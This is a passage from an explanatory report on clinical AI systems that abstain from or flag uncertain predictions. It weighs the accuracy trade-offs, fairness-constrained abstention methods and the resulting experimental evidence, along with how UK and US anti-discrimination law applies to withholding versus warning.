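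Clinicians were misled most often when the AI's estimated risk of a tear was between about 5% and 53%. This happened even though the screen showed the AI's low confidence and the researchers had warned them not to rely on such predictions. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the AI hid its predictions wherever it was more likely to mislead than to correct, which affected 16 of the 200 scans:

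| | Every prediction shown | Predictions for 16 scans hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Times the AI misled a clinician | 132 | 77 |
| Times the AI corrected a clinician | 833 | 806 |
| All mistakes in 8,000 readings | 290 | 265 |

Hiding predictions prevented 42% of the misleading events but reduced total mistakes by only 9%. It raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points for having the AI at all. Even this small gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide using the same readings on which they estimated the benefit. They also assumed that clinicians would go back to their unaided diagnosis when a prediction was hidden.

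The benefit of suppression depended on how good the clinicians were. Sports medicine experts were right 96.5% of the time alone, and suppression would have prevented 12% of the mistakes they made with the AI. Orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training were right 79.0% of the time alone and 95.5% with the AI, and suppression would have prevented only 5% of their mistakes with it. The best range of predictions to hide also differed between the groups.

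The study did not compare groups of patients, but its results suggest one way withholding could be unfair. If poorer patients are more likely to see a clinician without specialist training, a rule designed around specialists would withhold too many predictions from the clinicians who treat them. A hospital could withhold predictions equally often for rich and poor patients and still do more harm to the poor ones, because their clinicians are more likely to be wrong when they decide without the AI.

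### Deferring less often to a biased clinician

Learning to defer, in which the system's choice to defer also depends on how well the human would do, was an early attempt to deal with this. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argued that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should probably defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases.

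Suppose a model finds 75% of sick patients in both group A and group B, and clinicians alone find 80% in group A and 60% in group B. If clinicians decide every case, the gap between the groups is 20 points. If the model decides every case, there is no gap, but it misses some patients in group A whom clinicians would have found. If the system passes only group A's cases to clinicians, 80% of sick patients are found in group A and 75% in group B. The gap is then 5 points, and neither group does worse than if the model decided every case. However, this requires the system to abstain at very different rates in the two groups.

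Madras and colleagues train such a system by adding a penalty for unfairness to the usual loss for learning to defer. The penalty is based on the same average of two gaps that Brown and colleagues later used to evaluate suppression. Unlike in the emergency-department simulation, the model makes the final decision on every case it does not defer.

Their health experiment used insurance records to predict whether patients had any of the serious illnesses counted in the Charlson Index, a score related to the risk of death in the next several years. Another model stood in for the human and was also given the patient's main type of condition. It was wrong 16% of the time, compared with 21% for an ordinary model without that information.

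In one setup, the researchers made the simulated human unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions for men. If its error rate was initially 16% for both sexes, this would raise the rate for men to about 36%, far worse than the ordinary model's. The system that learned to defer passed women's cases to the human more often and men's less often, especially compared with a system that ignored the human's skill. The most accurate versions were also the most accurate for the worst-served of four groups defined by age and sex, so the overall gain did not come from lower accuracy for that group.

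The clearest evidence on deliberate bias comes from data on reoffending rather than health. When the simulated human was strongly biased by race, the system deferred to the human less often overall and at different rates for the two racial groups. This offset some of the bias.

These experiments show that unequal abstention can be the fairer choice, but under very convenient conditions, because the simulated human's weakness exactly matched one recorded characteristic. A hospital would need to know how accurate its clinicians are for each group, judged by an outcome that does not depend on their decisions. With an outcome like the one at discharge in the emergency-department simulation, the system would learn that clinicians who admit a patient are never wrong.

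Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out other practical problems. Training needs a human decision on every case, but once the system is running, humans decide only the cases it defers, so a hospital can't simply retrain the system on the data collected during use. The model also stops learning about cases it expects to defer. It would therefore give poor advice if a clinician asked to see its prediction on one of them, and it couldn't reliably handle those cases if clinicians were temporarily unavailable.

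Later systems avoid some of this by leaving the original model alone and learning only when to use it. DeepMind reports that one such system, CoDoC, reduced false positives by 25% on a large UK mammography dataset, compared with commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. The test was a hypothetical scenario using past data, and the overall results don't show whether every group of women benefited.

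### Better models make withholding more costly

The emergency-department simulation is most useful for testing what happens when the model improves and the clinicians stay the same. At Vanderbilt triage, using the logistic-regression auditor instead of showing every prediction lowered the score by 0.012 with the realistic model and by 0.099 with the 95% model. At Vanderbilt discharge, withholding predictions raised the score by at least 0.091 with the realistic model but lowered it by at least 0.044 with the 95% model.

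This follows from the break-even condition. As a model improves, more of the withheld predictions would have been right, while unaided clinicians are no better than before. If a hospital upgrades the model but keeps its old auditor or confidence threshold, withholding could start to cause more errors than it prevents.

At triage, models may already predict better than nurses. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* reports that nurses at a Canadian hospital were right about 85.8% of patients, but identified only 30–40% of those who were later admitted. Their overall accuracy was high mostly because most patients went home and the nurses correctly predicted this. Triage nurses have less information than anyone who sees the patient later, so the low detection rate partly reflects the task rather than their skill. But when a model abstains at triage, the decision is left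 to a nurse with that limited information.

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* compares a model's predictions with nurses' at Mount Sinai in New York. The study covered nearly 50,000 visits and more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The model alone was correct for 86.7% of patients, and the model's and nurses' predictions combined were correct for 86.2%.

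This doesn't show that nurses have nothing to add on uncertain cases. The researchers combined the predictions by voting, and predicted admission only if more than half the votes were for it. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, a nurse could overrule the model when it predicted admission, but never when it didn't. A better test would compare the model's predictions with the nurses' only for patients where the model's predictions were uncertain.

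In other tasks, clinicians and AI are closer in accuracy. AI detects torn knee ligaments about as well as radiologists do, according to *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists*, a meta-analysis by Moraes de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues. If neither is clearly better overall, the value of withholding depends on whether clinicians and the AI make different mistakes. Clinicians who can correctly read the scans the AI gets wrong would do well without its predictions on those scans, but clinicians who find the same scans difficult would not.

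The balance can also differ between groups of patients seen by the same clinicians. A new model might be much better than clinicians at recognizing heart attacks in women but only slightly better in men. Withholding the same share of predictions for both sexes would make women lose more than men, and their loss would grow with each upgrade that widened the model's lead over clinicians. To detect this, a hospital would have to compare the model with its unaided clinicians separately for women and men, on the cases whose predictions it plans to withhold, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

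## Can abstention be made fair by design, and at what price?

A developer can build a fairness rule into an abstaining system, but first has to decide what should be equal across groups. It could be the abstention rate, the error rate on cases where the prediction is shown, or the error rate for all patients after clinicians have decided. If the system shows lists of possible diagnoses, it could also be the length of those lists.

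Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't reliably produce fairness by itself. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, abstaining reduced errors, but methods that did not abstain did best on five of the six fairness measures.

### Why the goals conflict

Suppose groups A and B have 400 patients each. The model's predictions are good (right 90% of the time) for 360 patients in group A and 240 in group B, and poor (right half the time) for the rest. As in the earlier invented example, clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, 80% after correct advice and 55% after wrong advice. They are therefore right more often with good predictions than alone, and less often with poor ones.

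| Rule | Abstention rate, A / B | Wrong among shown, A / B | Clinicians' errors, all patients, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold only the poor predictions | 10% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 93 / 102 |
| Withhold the least certain 10% in each group | 10% / 10% | 10% / 23% | 93 / 105 |
| Withhold the least certain 40% in each group | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 102 / 102 |

The first rule is best for both groups, although its abstention rates are very unequal. The second equalizes those rates by showing 120 poor predictions for group B, which causes three more errors. The third makes all three measures equal, but only by hiding 120 good predictions for group A. This causes nine more errors in group A and prevents none in group B.

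No abstention rule can bring group B's errors below 102, because the first rule already withholds exactly the predictions that do harm. Reducing the errors further would require a better model or better unaided decisions by clinicians.

### Equal shares of positive predictions

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, derive the most accurate system that meets two conditions. The designer chooses a coverage *c* for each group, such as 90%. The system must also give a positive prediction to the same share of shown cases in every group, a standard called demographic parity. In symbols, the system minimizes

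P(wrong | shown)

subject to, for every group *s*,

P(shown | *s*) = *c*ₛ and P(positive | shown, *s*) = P(positive | shown).

Chow's rule sets a penalty for each abstention. Schreuder and Chzhen set the coverage directly because nobody can know in advance which penalty will lead to a workable number of abstentions.

In the solution, each group has its own band of risks in which the system abstains. The system predicts "yes" above the band and "no" below it. The fairness condition sets the centre of the band, and both conditions affect its width. If the band were 35% to 55% for one group and 50% to 60% for another, a patient with a 57% risk would get a "yes" in the first group and no prediction in the second.

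A developer can add these bands to a finished model without collecting more outcome data. Coverage and the share of positive predictions depend only on the model's scores and the patients' groups, so the developer can set the cut-offs using patients whose diagnoses are unknown. This makes it easier to collect plenty of data on small groups. However, a very inaccurate model can meet both conditions, because neither depends on whether its predictions are correct.

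Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on census income data and German credit data, comparing men and women at abstention rates from 1% to 20%. Forcing equal positive rates normally lowers accuracy. On the census data, a moderate abstention rate restored accuracy on shown cases to the original model's level or higher for both sexes. On the credit data, they report that abstaining on 1% of people kept accuracy at its original level and made the predictions much fairer. But the test set had 200 people, so 1% is two people, and most of the gain in fairness must have come from using different cut-offs for men and women.

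These results leave out patients whose predictions the system withheld. Suppose a disease affects 40 of 100 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, and a model classifies every patient correctly. The system can equalize the two groups' positive rates by withholding 20 positive predictions in group A and 20 negative ones in group B. Each group then has 80 patients whose predictions are shown, 20 of them positive. Both conditions hold and no shown prediction is wrong, so this is an optimal solution. But clinicians no longer see a positive prediction for half of the sick patients in group A, while they still see one for every sick patient in group B.

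Schreuder and Chzhen assume that whoever handles the withheld cases will do so accurately and fairly, and they warn users not to overlook this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the method could do the most harm to the group with more disease.

Equal positive rates are a strange goal for diagnosis anyway. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if a system has the same true and false positive rates in two groups, its overall error rate is at least

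min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × (1 − *d* / |*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ|).

*p* is the overall share of people with the condition, *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the shares in each group, and *d* is the gap in positive rates. In the example, *p* is 30%. If the system also had to make *d* zero and could not abstain, it would be wrong at least 30% of the time, which is no better than calling everyone healthy. Abstention avoids this limit because only patients whose predictions are shown are counted, and the disease affects 25% of those patients in each group.

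A designer can choose a different standard. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes a general method for adjusting a finished model to satisfy a limit on abstention, equal positive rates or equalized odds.

### How much abstention does fairness require?

In *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) calculate a minimum abstention rate. They add a "no harm" condition, which requires accuracy on shown cases to be at least as high in every group as the original model's.

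Suppose the original model is wrong about 10% of each group, and the share of people who should get a positive prediction is 30 percentage points higher in one group. If the designer accepts a 10-point gap in positive rates, the system need not abstain. To keep the gap to 5 points, it must abstain on at least 5.6% of the group with more positives, which in medicine is usually the sicker group. By the same formula, eliminating the gap requires abstaining on at least 11.1% of that group.

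The price is low partly because the method can also reverse predictions. Suppose 50 of 100 patients in one group are sick and 20 of 100 in the other. The system could miss ten sick patients in the first group and wrongly flag ten healthy ones in the second. It would then flag 40 patients in the first group and 30 in the second, a gap of 10 points. Accuracy is still 90% in both groups, which meets the "no harm" condition, but a hospital could hardly accept this result.

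Yin and colleagues also prove that their method can always achieve equal opportunity or equalized odds on training cases, even without abstaining. The method has the correct answers for those cases, but for new patients, other models have to imitate the choices made in training, and the proof doesn't cover how well they do it.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a system that looks for individual predictions that may be unfair. It first searches for subgroups at risk of unfair treatment. In one illustration, the classifier labels 90% of Black people with a master's degree as having a low income, compared with 40% of other people with that degree. The system then compares each person in such a subgroup with similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men. If a confident prediction seems unfair, the system normally withholds it and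 gives a human reviewer the reasons.

The system reverses any prediction that seems both unfair and uncertain. Doing so would be dangerous in medicine, where a difference between groups can reflect a real difference in disease.

### Making sure every group gains

For numerical predictions, Shah and colleagues set a more modest goal in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*. As the system withholds more predictions, the average squared error on those it still shows must fall in every group. This rules out reducing error for women while increasing it for men, as happened with their data on medical expenses, but it allows error to fall much more in one group than in another.

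Their model condenses a patient's data into a summary, from which it predicts the outcome and its variance. During training, the researchers also fit a separate predictor for each group. For each patient, they compare how well the predictor for the patient's own group does against the predictor for a randomly chosen group. If the own-group predictor tends to do better, the summary is missing information about how the groups differ. A training penalty then pushes the model to include that information in the summary.

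One version of the method assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve around the prediction. The other drops this assumption and uses separate networks for the outcome and the variance.

On the medical expenses data, the second version lowered the error, averaged over all coverage levels, by 31% for men and 33% for women. On data about crime in US communities, the first version lowered this average error by 14% for communities where at least a fifth of residents were Black. The overall error rose by about 5%, which seems a small drawback. In a third test, on cognitive scores of premature infants, the error fell by 19% for boys and hardly changed for girls, but the main test set had only about 28 infants and the scores were simulated.

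The penalty encourages the intended pattern but doesn't guarantee it. Like the earlier methods, it also considers only the shown cases.

### Abstaining only when the data rule out both answers

The Bayesian method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, by O'Neill and Costello, tries to avoid penalizing small groups. It first puts together everyone with identical recorded characteristics. If *T* of *N* such people have the outcome, and nothing else is known, the plausible values of the true rate follow the distribution

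Beta(*T* + 1, *N* − *T* + 1).

Identical people must get the same prediction, so the method can only predict "yes" for all of them or "no" for all of them. It tests whether it is plausible that everyone in a new sample of *N* similar people has the outcome, and whether it is plausible that no one does. If only one of these is plausible, the method predicts it. If both are plausible, it chooses the one that best fits the evidence on broader groups, such as all women of the same age. If neither is plausible, it abstains.

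For example, if three of six people have the outcome, the true rate is very uncertain (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points), so both answers are plausible and the method makes a prediction. If 51 of 100 people have it, the standard deviation is only 5 points, so the data rule out both answers and the method abstains.

A confidence threshold that took sample size into account would tend to abstain on small sets of people with identical records, which could make a big difference to minorities. In the census data, 37% of non-white people were in such sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

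The drawback is a lot of abstention elsewhere. The method withheld 50.4% of predictions on the census data, 9.6% on data about reoffending and 11.3% on data about bank customers. It can also withhold quite accurate predictions. If 200 of 1,000 identical patients are sick, predicting "no" would be right for 80% of them, but the method abstains because the data rule out a sickness rate of zero. If 2 of 10 are sick, it still makes a prediction. If a hospital collected more records on a minority, the system could therefore abstain more often for those patients.

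On the reoffending data, the method was right about 77.6% of the people it made predictions for, compared with 67% to 69% for three ordinary models on the same people. But O'Neill and Costello tested it on the same records it had learned from. Those 5,388 people had 1,485 combinations of characteristics, an average of fewer than four people per combination, so the method may partly have memorized the answers. They argue that it cannot overfit in the usual sense, but they leave testing it on new people to later work.

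### Equal reliability or equally short lists?

The best evidence on how people respond to fairness rules comes from an experiment on prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. As with the skin conditions described earlier, a separate cut-off for each group makes the lists about equally reliable across groups, but can make some groups' lists much longer than a single cut-off would.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on 600 people recruited online, using three non-clinical tasks. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (20 possible answers), an occupation from a written biography (10), or an emotion from a voice recording (8). The researchers compared four age categories for the photographs, one of them "unknown", and men and women for the other two tasks.

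In each task, 50 participants worked without help, and three other groups of 50 each used a different kind of list. The first kind used one cut-off, the second used separate cut-offs, and the third was designed to have a chosen average length. All three were designed to contain the right answer about 90% of the time. Each participant did 20 practice trials and then 50 that counted, which gave 30,000 responses in total.

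The researchers calculated how much each kind of list raised the odds of a right answer for each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally. The difference in average list length between groups is in brackets.

| Task | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Chosen average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 (0.75) | 1.51 (3.16) | 1.11 (1.10) |
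| Biographies | 1.12 (0.03) | 1.33 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.01) |
| Voices | 1.01 (0.07) | 1.28 (0.71) | 1.02 (0.12) |

In all three tasks, separate cut-offs made the benefits less equal than one cut-off did. For photographs of older people, the odds of a right answer were 8% higher with one cut-off and 9% lower with separate cut-offs than with no help, although neither difference was statistically significant. This is probably because the model has to give longer lists to be equally reliable for a group on which it is less accurate, and longer lists help people less.

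Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving every group equally long lists, or a single answer equally often. The second option resembles equalizing abstention rates in a system that shows only single answers.

The evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence against separate cut-offs. None of the lists was designed to have equal lengths across groups, so the advice relies on a correlation. In the biography task, the lists with a chosen average length were almost equally long for men and women, but women benefited much more.

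The ratio also measures how equally the groups improve, and equal improvement is not always the fairest result. For biographies, switching from one cut-off to separate ones raised the improvement in odds from 46% to 91% for women and lowered it from 63% to 44% for men. If participants were initially worse at judging women's biographies, this change could have made their final accuracy for women and men more equal.

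*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three tasks with language models in place of people and added a fourth, on income. Separate cut-offs again made the benefits less equal in the three original tasks. Across five ways of building the lists, benefits tended to be more equal when the groups' lists were closer in length. But the language models are a rough substitute for people. With separate cut-offs for voices, the group that benefited most had a 79% larger improvement in odds than the other group, compared with 28% in the human experiment. Liu and colleagues recommend setting separate cut-offs for clusters of similarly difficult answers instead of for groups of people.

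A hospital should be cautious about making the lists equally long. With a single cut-off, the share of lists for photographs that contained the right answer differed by up to 11 percentage points between age groups. A short list that leaves out a cancer could be worse than a long one that includes it. Cases can also be ambiguous in themselves, as *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) explains, so some long lists may be unavoidable, and shortening them would only hide the uncertainty.

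### What a hospital would need

The methods differ in the data they require:

| Method | Patient's group needed for each prediction? | Data needed to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Schreuder and Chzhen's bands | Yes | A finished model and undiagnosed patients from each group |
| Shah and colleagues' training | No, only in training | Known outcomes, with enough patients to train a predictor for each group |
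| O'Neill and Costello's Bayesian method | Yes, if group is one of the recorded characteristics | Known outcomes, with all characteristics sorted into categories |
| Separate cut-offs for lists | Yes | Known diagnoses for each group |

If a method needs the patient's group for every prediction, it will fail when nobody has recorded that group or the record is wrong. It can also treat two patients with the same predicted risk differently because of their race or sex, which a hospital would have to justify to them. Shah and colleagues' approach and the group-robust training described earlier avoid this.

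Small groups are a problem for all of these methods. For two groups, Schreuder and Chzhen's formula guarantees with 95% confidence that a group's coverage is within about 8 percentage points of its target when the sample includes 1,000 of its patients. With 100 patients, the margin is 26 points. The guarantee for positive rates is much weaker. At 90% coverage, it allows a deviation of about 30 points even with 10,000 patients in each group. These are worst cases, and the method did far better in the experiments, but a hospital with 100 patients from a minority group can't rely on the guarantee.

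The patients also have to stay similar to those in the original data. If a clinic starts to see older patients or buys a new scanner, more cases from one group may fall in the range where the system abstains. Schreuder and Chzhen's bands are the easiest to update because the hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. The Bayesian method is much harder to update because it has to solve the whole problem again for each new combination of characteristics.

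None of these methods directly limits errors among all patients, because none uses data on how clinicians decide the withheld cases. Learning to defer can limit these errors if the hospital knows how accurate its unaided clinicians are for each group. Without that information, a developer who equalizes what the system shows for each group cannot tell whether the groups receive equally good care.

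## Is it better to show an uncertain prediction with a warning?

A hospital can show clinicians every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this is easier to defend under UK discrimination law than withholding them. The legal argument is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence that clinicians make better decisions with a flagged prediction than with none.

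### The argument for a yellow flag

The researchers compare two systems with the same uncertainty threshold. Above it, one system withholds the prediction and the other shows it with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted risk *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when the risk is 50% and 0 when the risk is 0% or 100%. It exceeds a threshold of about 0.81 when the risk is between 25% and 75%, the same band as in the sepsis study.

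Their argument runs as follows:

1. Models tend to be less certain about groups that the training data represent poorly.
2. A system that withholds uncertain predictions therefore sends more people from those groups to an unaided decision-maker, who may be slower and less consistent.
3. Withholding also discards a prediction that could have led to a better decision.
4. A warning can make people more careful without a separate process or any loss of information.

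They conclude that abstention is harder to justify, because the law asks whether a less discriminatory option is available.

In medicine, the claim about uneven uncertainty is true of some models and not others, so a hospital would have to check its own. The claim about lost information holds if the model's accuracy is above the break-even point. The claim that a warning makes people more careful is the weakest, and the researchers accept that nobody yet knows whether such warnings improve decisions in practice.

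### Discrimination under the UK Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Good intentions are no defence, and the law allows very few exceptions. The Act also bans indirect discrimination, which means applying a rule to everyone that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify the rule.

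An uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required a very close link before they treat a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is for sex. Uncertainty has many causes, including poor data and conflicting information, so its link to any one group is much looser. The question is still open, because Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly if the outcome would have been different without the protected characteristic.

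Thresholds that differ by group are riskier. The researchers list them among the less discriminatory alternatives to abstention, but they could lead a system to show a prediction to one patient's doctor and withhold it from another's because of the patients' race or sex. That looks much more like direct discrimination, which a hospital could not defend by showing that it had good reasons. The methods described earlier that use separate cut-offs for each group could have the same problem.

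Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim against an ordinary threshold. Suppose a hospital's system withholds predictions for 10% of White patients and 20% of Black patients. A Black patient could argue that the threshold leads to longer waits or less consistent decisions for Black patients. The hospital would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim:

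- **Aim:** Reducing wrong decisions would probably count as legitimate.
- **Effect:** The hospital would need evidence that its clinicians make fewer mistakes on these cases without the predictions, which is the same comparison as the break-even.
- **Necessity:** If recalibrating the model or adding a warning would achieve the aim with less disadvantage, the hospital would have to explain why it did not do that.

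The patient's case would be stronger if the difference came from poor calibration for Black patients, because the hospital could have corrected it.

Under the necessity test, the legal argument depends on clinical evidence, because a warning is a real alternative only if it also prevents mistakes. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding bad predictions raised diagnostic accuracy, but no group saw those predictions with a warning. The hospital has to justify the threshold, and it could not use this result to show that a warning would have worked less well.

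Flags could be indirect discrimination too, because they would appear more often for the same groups. If they led clinicians to dismiss good advice about those patients, the hospital would have to justify using them. Flags would probably be easier to justify than withholding predictions, since every patient goes through the same process and the clinician still sees the prediction.

### From loans and sentences to patients

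The researchers apply their analysis to consumer credit and the risk of reoffending. In both cases, the model predicts something that hasn't happened yet, so a loan officer or judge can't observe it either. Some medical predictions are similar, such as whether a patient with psychosis will be in remission in several weeks. But a diagnosis concerns a disease the patient already has, and a clinician can look for it by examining the patient or ordering a test.

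This makes it harder to assume that patients are worse off when a system abstains. In the English eye-screening programme, a human grader would read the photograph, so a patient might struggle to show that abstention had seriously disadvantaged them. A patient who had to visit another clinic on another day, as in Thailand, would have a much stronger case.

The favourable decision is also easier to identify in credit and sentencing than in medicine. Most applicants want the loan, and defendants want the lighter sentence. Patients can be harmed by a missed disease or by needless treatment, so a higher rate of positive diagnoses doesn't mean a group is better off.

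The Act does not protect people under 18 from age discrimination in services, so a system could withhold predictions for children far more often than for adults without giving the children a claim on grounds of age.

The public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality, is the legal duty that carries over best. Private lenders have no equivalent duty. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and this finding did not require proof that the software was biased. The researchers infer that a public body should ask a supplier about calibration within each group before buying a tool, and should keep monitoring it afterwards. By the same reasoning, an NHS hospital should ask how often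 a system abstains for each group.

Data protection law also treats hospitals differently from lenders. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK organisations can generally make decisions with no meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. The older restrictions still apply to decisions that use special categories of data, which include health data. A hospital that withholds uncertain predictions may still not comply, because if clinicians approve every confident prediction without checking it, those decisions may in practice be automated.

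### The US rule on decision support tools

The main US rule on discrimination through clinical AI is section 92.210 of title 45, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). It covers hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health department funding. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", automated or not. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

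The rule doesn't mention abstention or require anyone to measure abstention rates. A hospital clearly has to identify a sepsis model that uses a patient's age. It probably doesn't have to identify software that analyses only a retinal photograph, even if the software rejects photographs from older patients twice as often. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that software.

Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions.

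It is less clear what now counts as discrimination. In July 2026, HHS, the federal health department, ended liability for unequal effects under its Title VI rules, which cover race, colour and national origin. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing over unequal effects under Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains, so that law now offers effectively no remedy for such effects. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses the change's possible effects on racial and ethnic health disparities.

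The July change applies only to Title VI. Section 92.210 implements part of the Affordable Care Act, but that part relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination, so it is unclear whether a hospital would break the rule if its system abstained more often on Black patients without anyone intending it. In the UK, the same facts could support a claim unless the hospital justified its threshold.

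### When a warning beats withholding

Showing an uncertain prediction with a warning is better than withholding it only if clinicians do better with the prediction and warning than with no prediction. The invented clinicians from earlier are right 70% of the time on their own. The table shows how often they would be right if they saw a prediction with a warning, depending on how they respond to the warning.

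| Response to the flag | After correct / wrong advice | If the model is right on 50% of these cases | If it is right on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 80% / 55% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Give all flagged advice half as much weight | 75% / 62.5% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Check the case and catch more of the errors | 78% / 65% | 71.5% | 74.1% |
| Assume the prediction is probably wrong | 65% / 72% | 68.5% | 67.1% |

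Giving flagged advice less weight reduces both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice, so the break-even stays at 60%, the same as without a flag. A flag lowers the break-even only if it helps clinicians tell correct predictions from wrong ones. If they do this as well as in the third row, the break-even falls to about 38%, and showing the prediction is better than withholding it. If they take the flag to mean the prediction is wrong, withholding is better in both columns.

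The case for showing an uncertain prediction with a warning is stronger if clinicians who are told the AI has withheld its prediction do worse than clinicians with no AI. In the 2025 experiment, they did worse in one respect, missing more treatments. Showing the prediction with a warning also prevents clinicians from misreading a missing prediction as "no disease".

### Experiments with clinicians

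No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see uncertain predictions with a warning, see them without one, or not see them. The most relevant recent evidence is a 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which seeing probabilities near the middle of the range made radiologists' assessments worse. Such probabilities already show uncertainty, so showing it may not be enough to prevent this effect, although the study did not test an explicit warning.

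The study of knee scans comes closer to testing such a warning, because it told clinicians when a prediction had low confidence. Clinicians made 640 readings of the 16 scans whose predictions the researchers later proposed to hide. Despite the warning, the AI's predictions misled clinicians in 55 of those readings and corrected them in 27.

That makes withholding look better for those scans, but the researchers selected them because the AI seemed more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. The study also had no group that saw the same predictions without a warning, so the warning may have prevented some mistakes, though clearly not all.

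### Ignored flags and biased overrides

*Unequal Uncertainty* gives a legal example of a warning that probably does little. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but required five written warnings with every report. The researchers doubt that these make judges much more sceptical. Judges have limited ability to evaluate such a tool, and a score they have seen can pull their own estimate towards it (anchoring). Withholding the score would prevent this.

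Clinicians may also stop noticing warnings if they see too many. If the German breast-screening software put a warning on the 39% of examinations it left unclassified, radiologists would probably treat the warning as routine. A stricter definition of "uncertain" would produce fewer warnings, but more of the poor predictions would appear without one.

A flag could also give a biased clinician an excuse to reject a correct prediction. The researchers cite evidence that most overrides of algorithms are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. That evidence comes from outside health care, but something similar could happen there. A doctor who tends to take women's chest pain less seriously could use a yellow flag to justify dismissing an AI's warning about a heart attack.

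Showing uncertain predictions with a warning can be better than withholding them, even if clinicians dismiss more of them in one group than in another. Suppose a model makes correct but uncertain predictions of disease for 100 patients in each of groups A and B, and clinicians would miss the disease in all of these patients without the model. If clinicians dismiss 30 of the flagged predictions in group A and 60 in group B, they find 70 patients in group A and 40 in group B. Withholding the predictions would remove this gap of 30 percentage points, but clinicians would then miss all 200 patients.

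It would be better to find out why clinicians reject the predictions. The researchers recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and the clinician's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Asking for reasons takes time, so a busy hospital might ask only about flagged predictions. It could then compare how often clinicians reject those predictions in each group of patients, and check whether they were right to.

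### What a warning should include

A yellow flag based on entropy can also warn about the wrong patients. Riley and colleagues describe CRASH, a tool that predicts outcomes after traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 48% to 69%. The entropy of a 59% risk is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, so the system would flag this prediction. Yet every risk in the interval is high, so the estimate is precise enough to be useful.

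The opposite happens with the heart-attack patient described earlier, whose estimated risk was 24% but could plausibly have been as high as 58%. The prediction's entropy is just under 0.81, so a system with that threshold would show it without a flag. For both patients, a clinician would learn much more from the interval than from whether the prediction was flagged.

For decisions with a treatment threshold, Riley and colleagues instead suggest calculating how much of the patient's uncertainty distribution falls on each side of it. If 60% is below the threshold and 40% above, the clinician may want more information before deciding. If nearly all of it is on one side, the uncertainty hardly matters. A system that flagged only the first kind of case would probably produce fewer flags, and each would give the clinician a reason to order a test.

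Accounting for uncertainty can reverse a recommendation. In one example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The usual calculation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible risks gives 4.7%, which favours no biopsy. Either choice would be reasonable because he is so close to his threshold, but a doctor who saw only "5.1%" would not know this.

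The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted also generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a type of cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival, and thought that an uncertainty interval might have led to different treatment. These opinions don't show that intervals lead to better decisions. Many people already find a single risk hard to interpret, and Riley and colleagues do not recommend giving every patient an interval by default.

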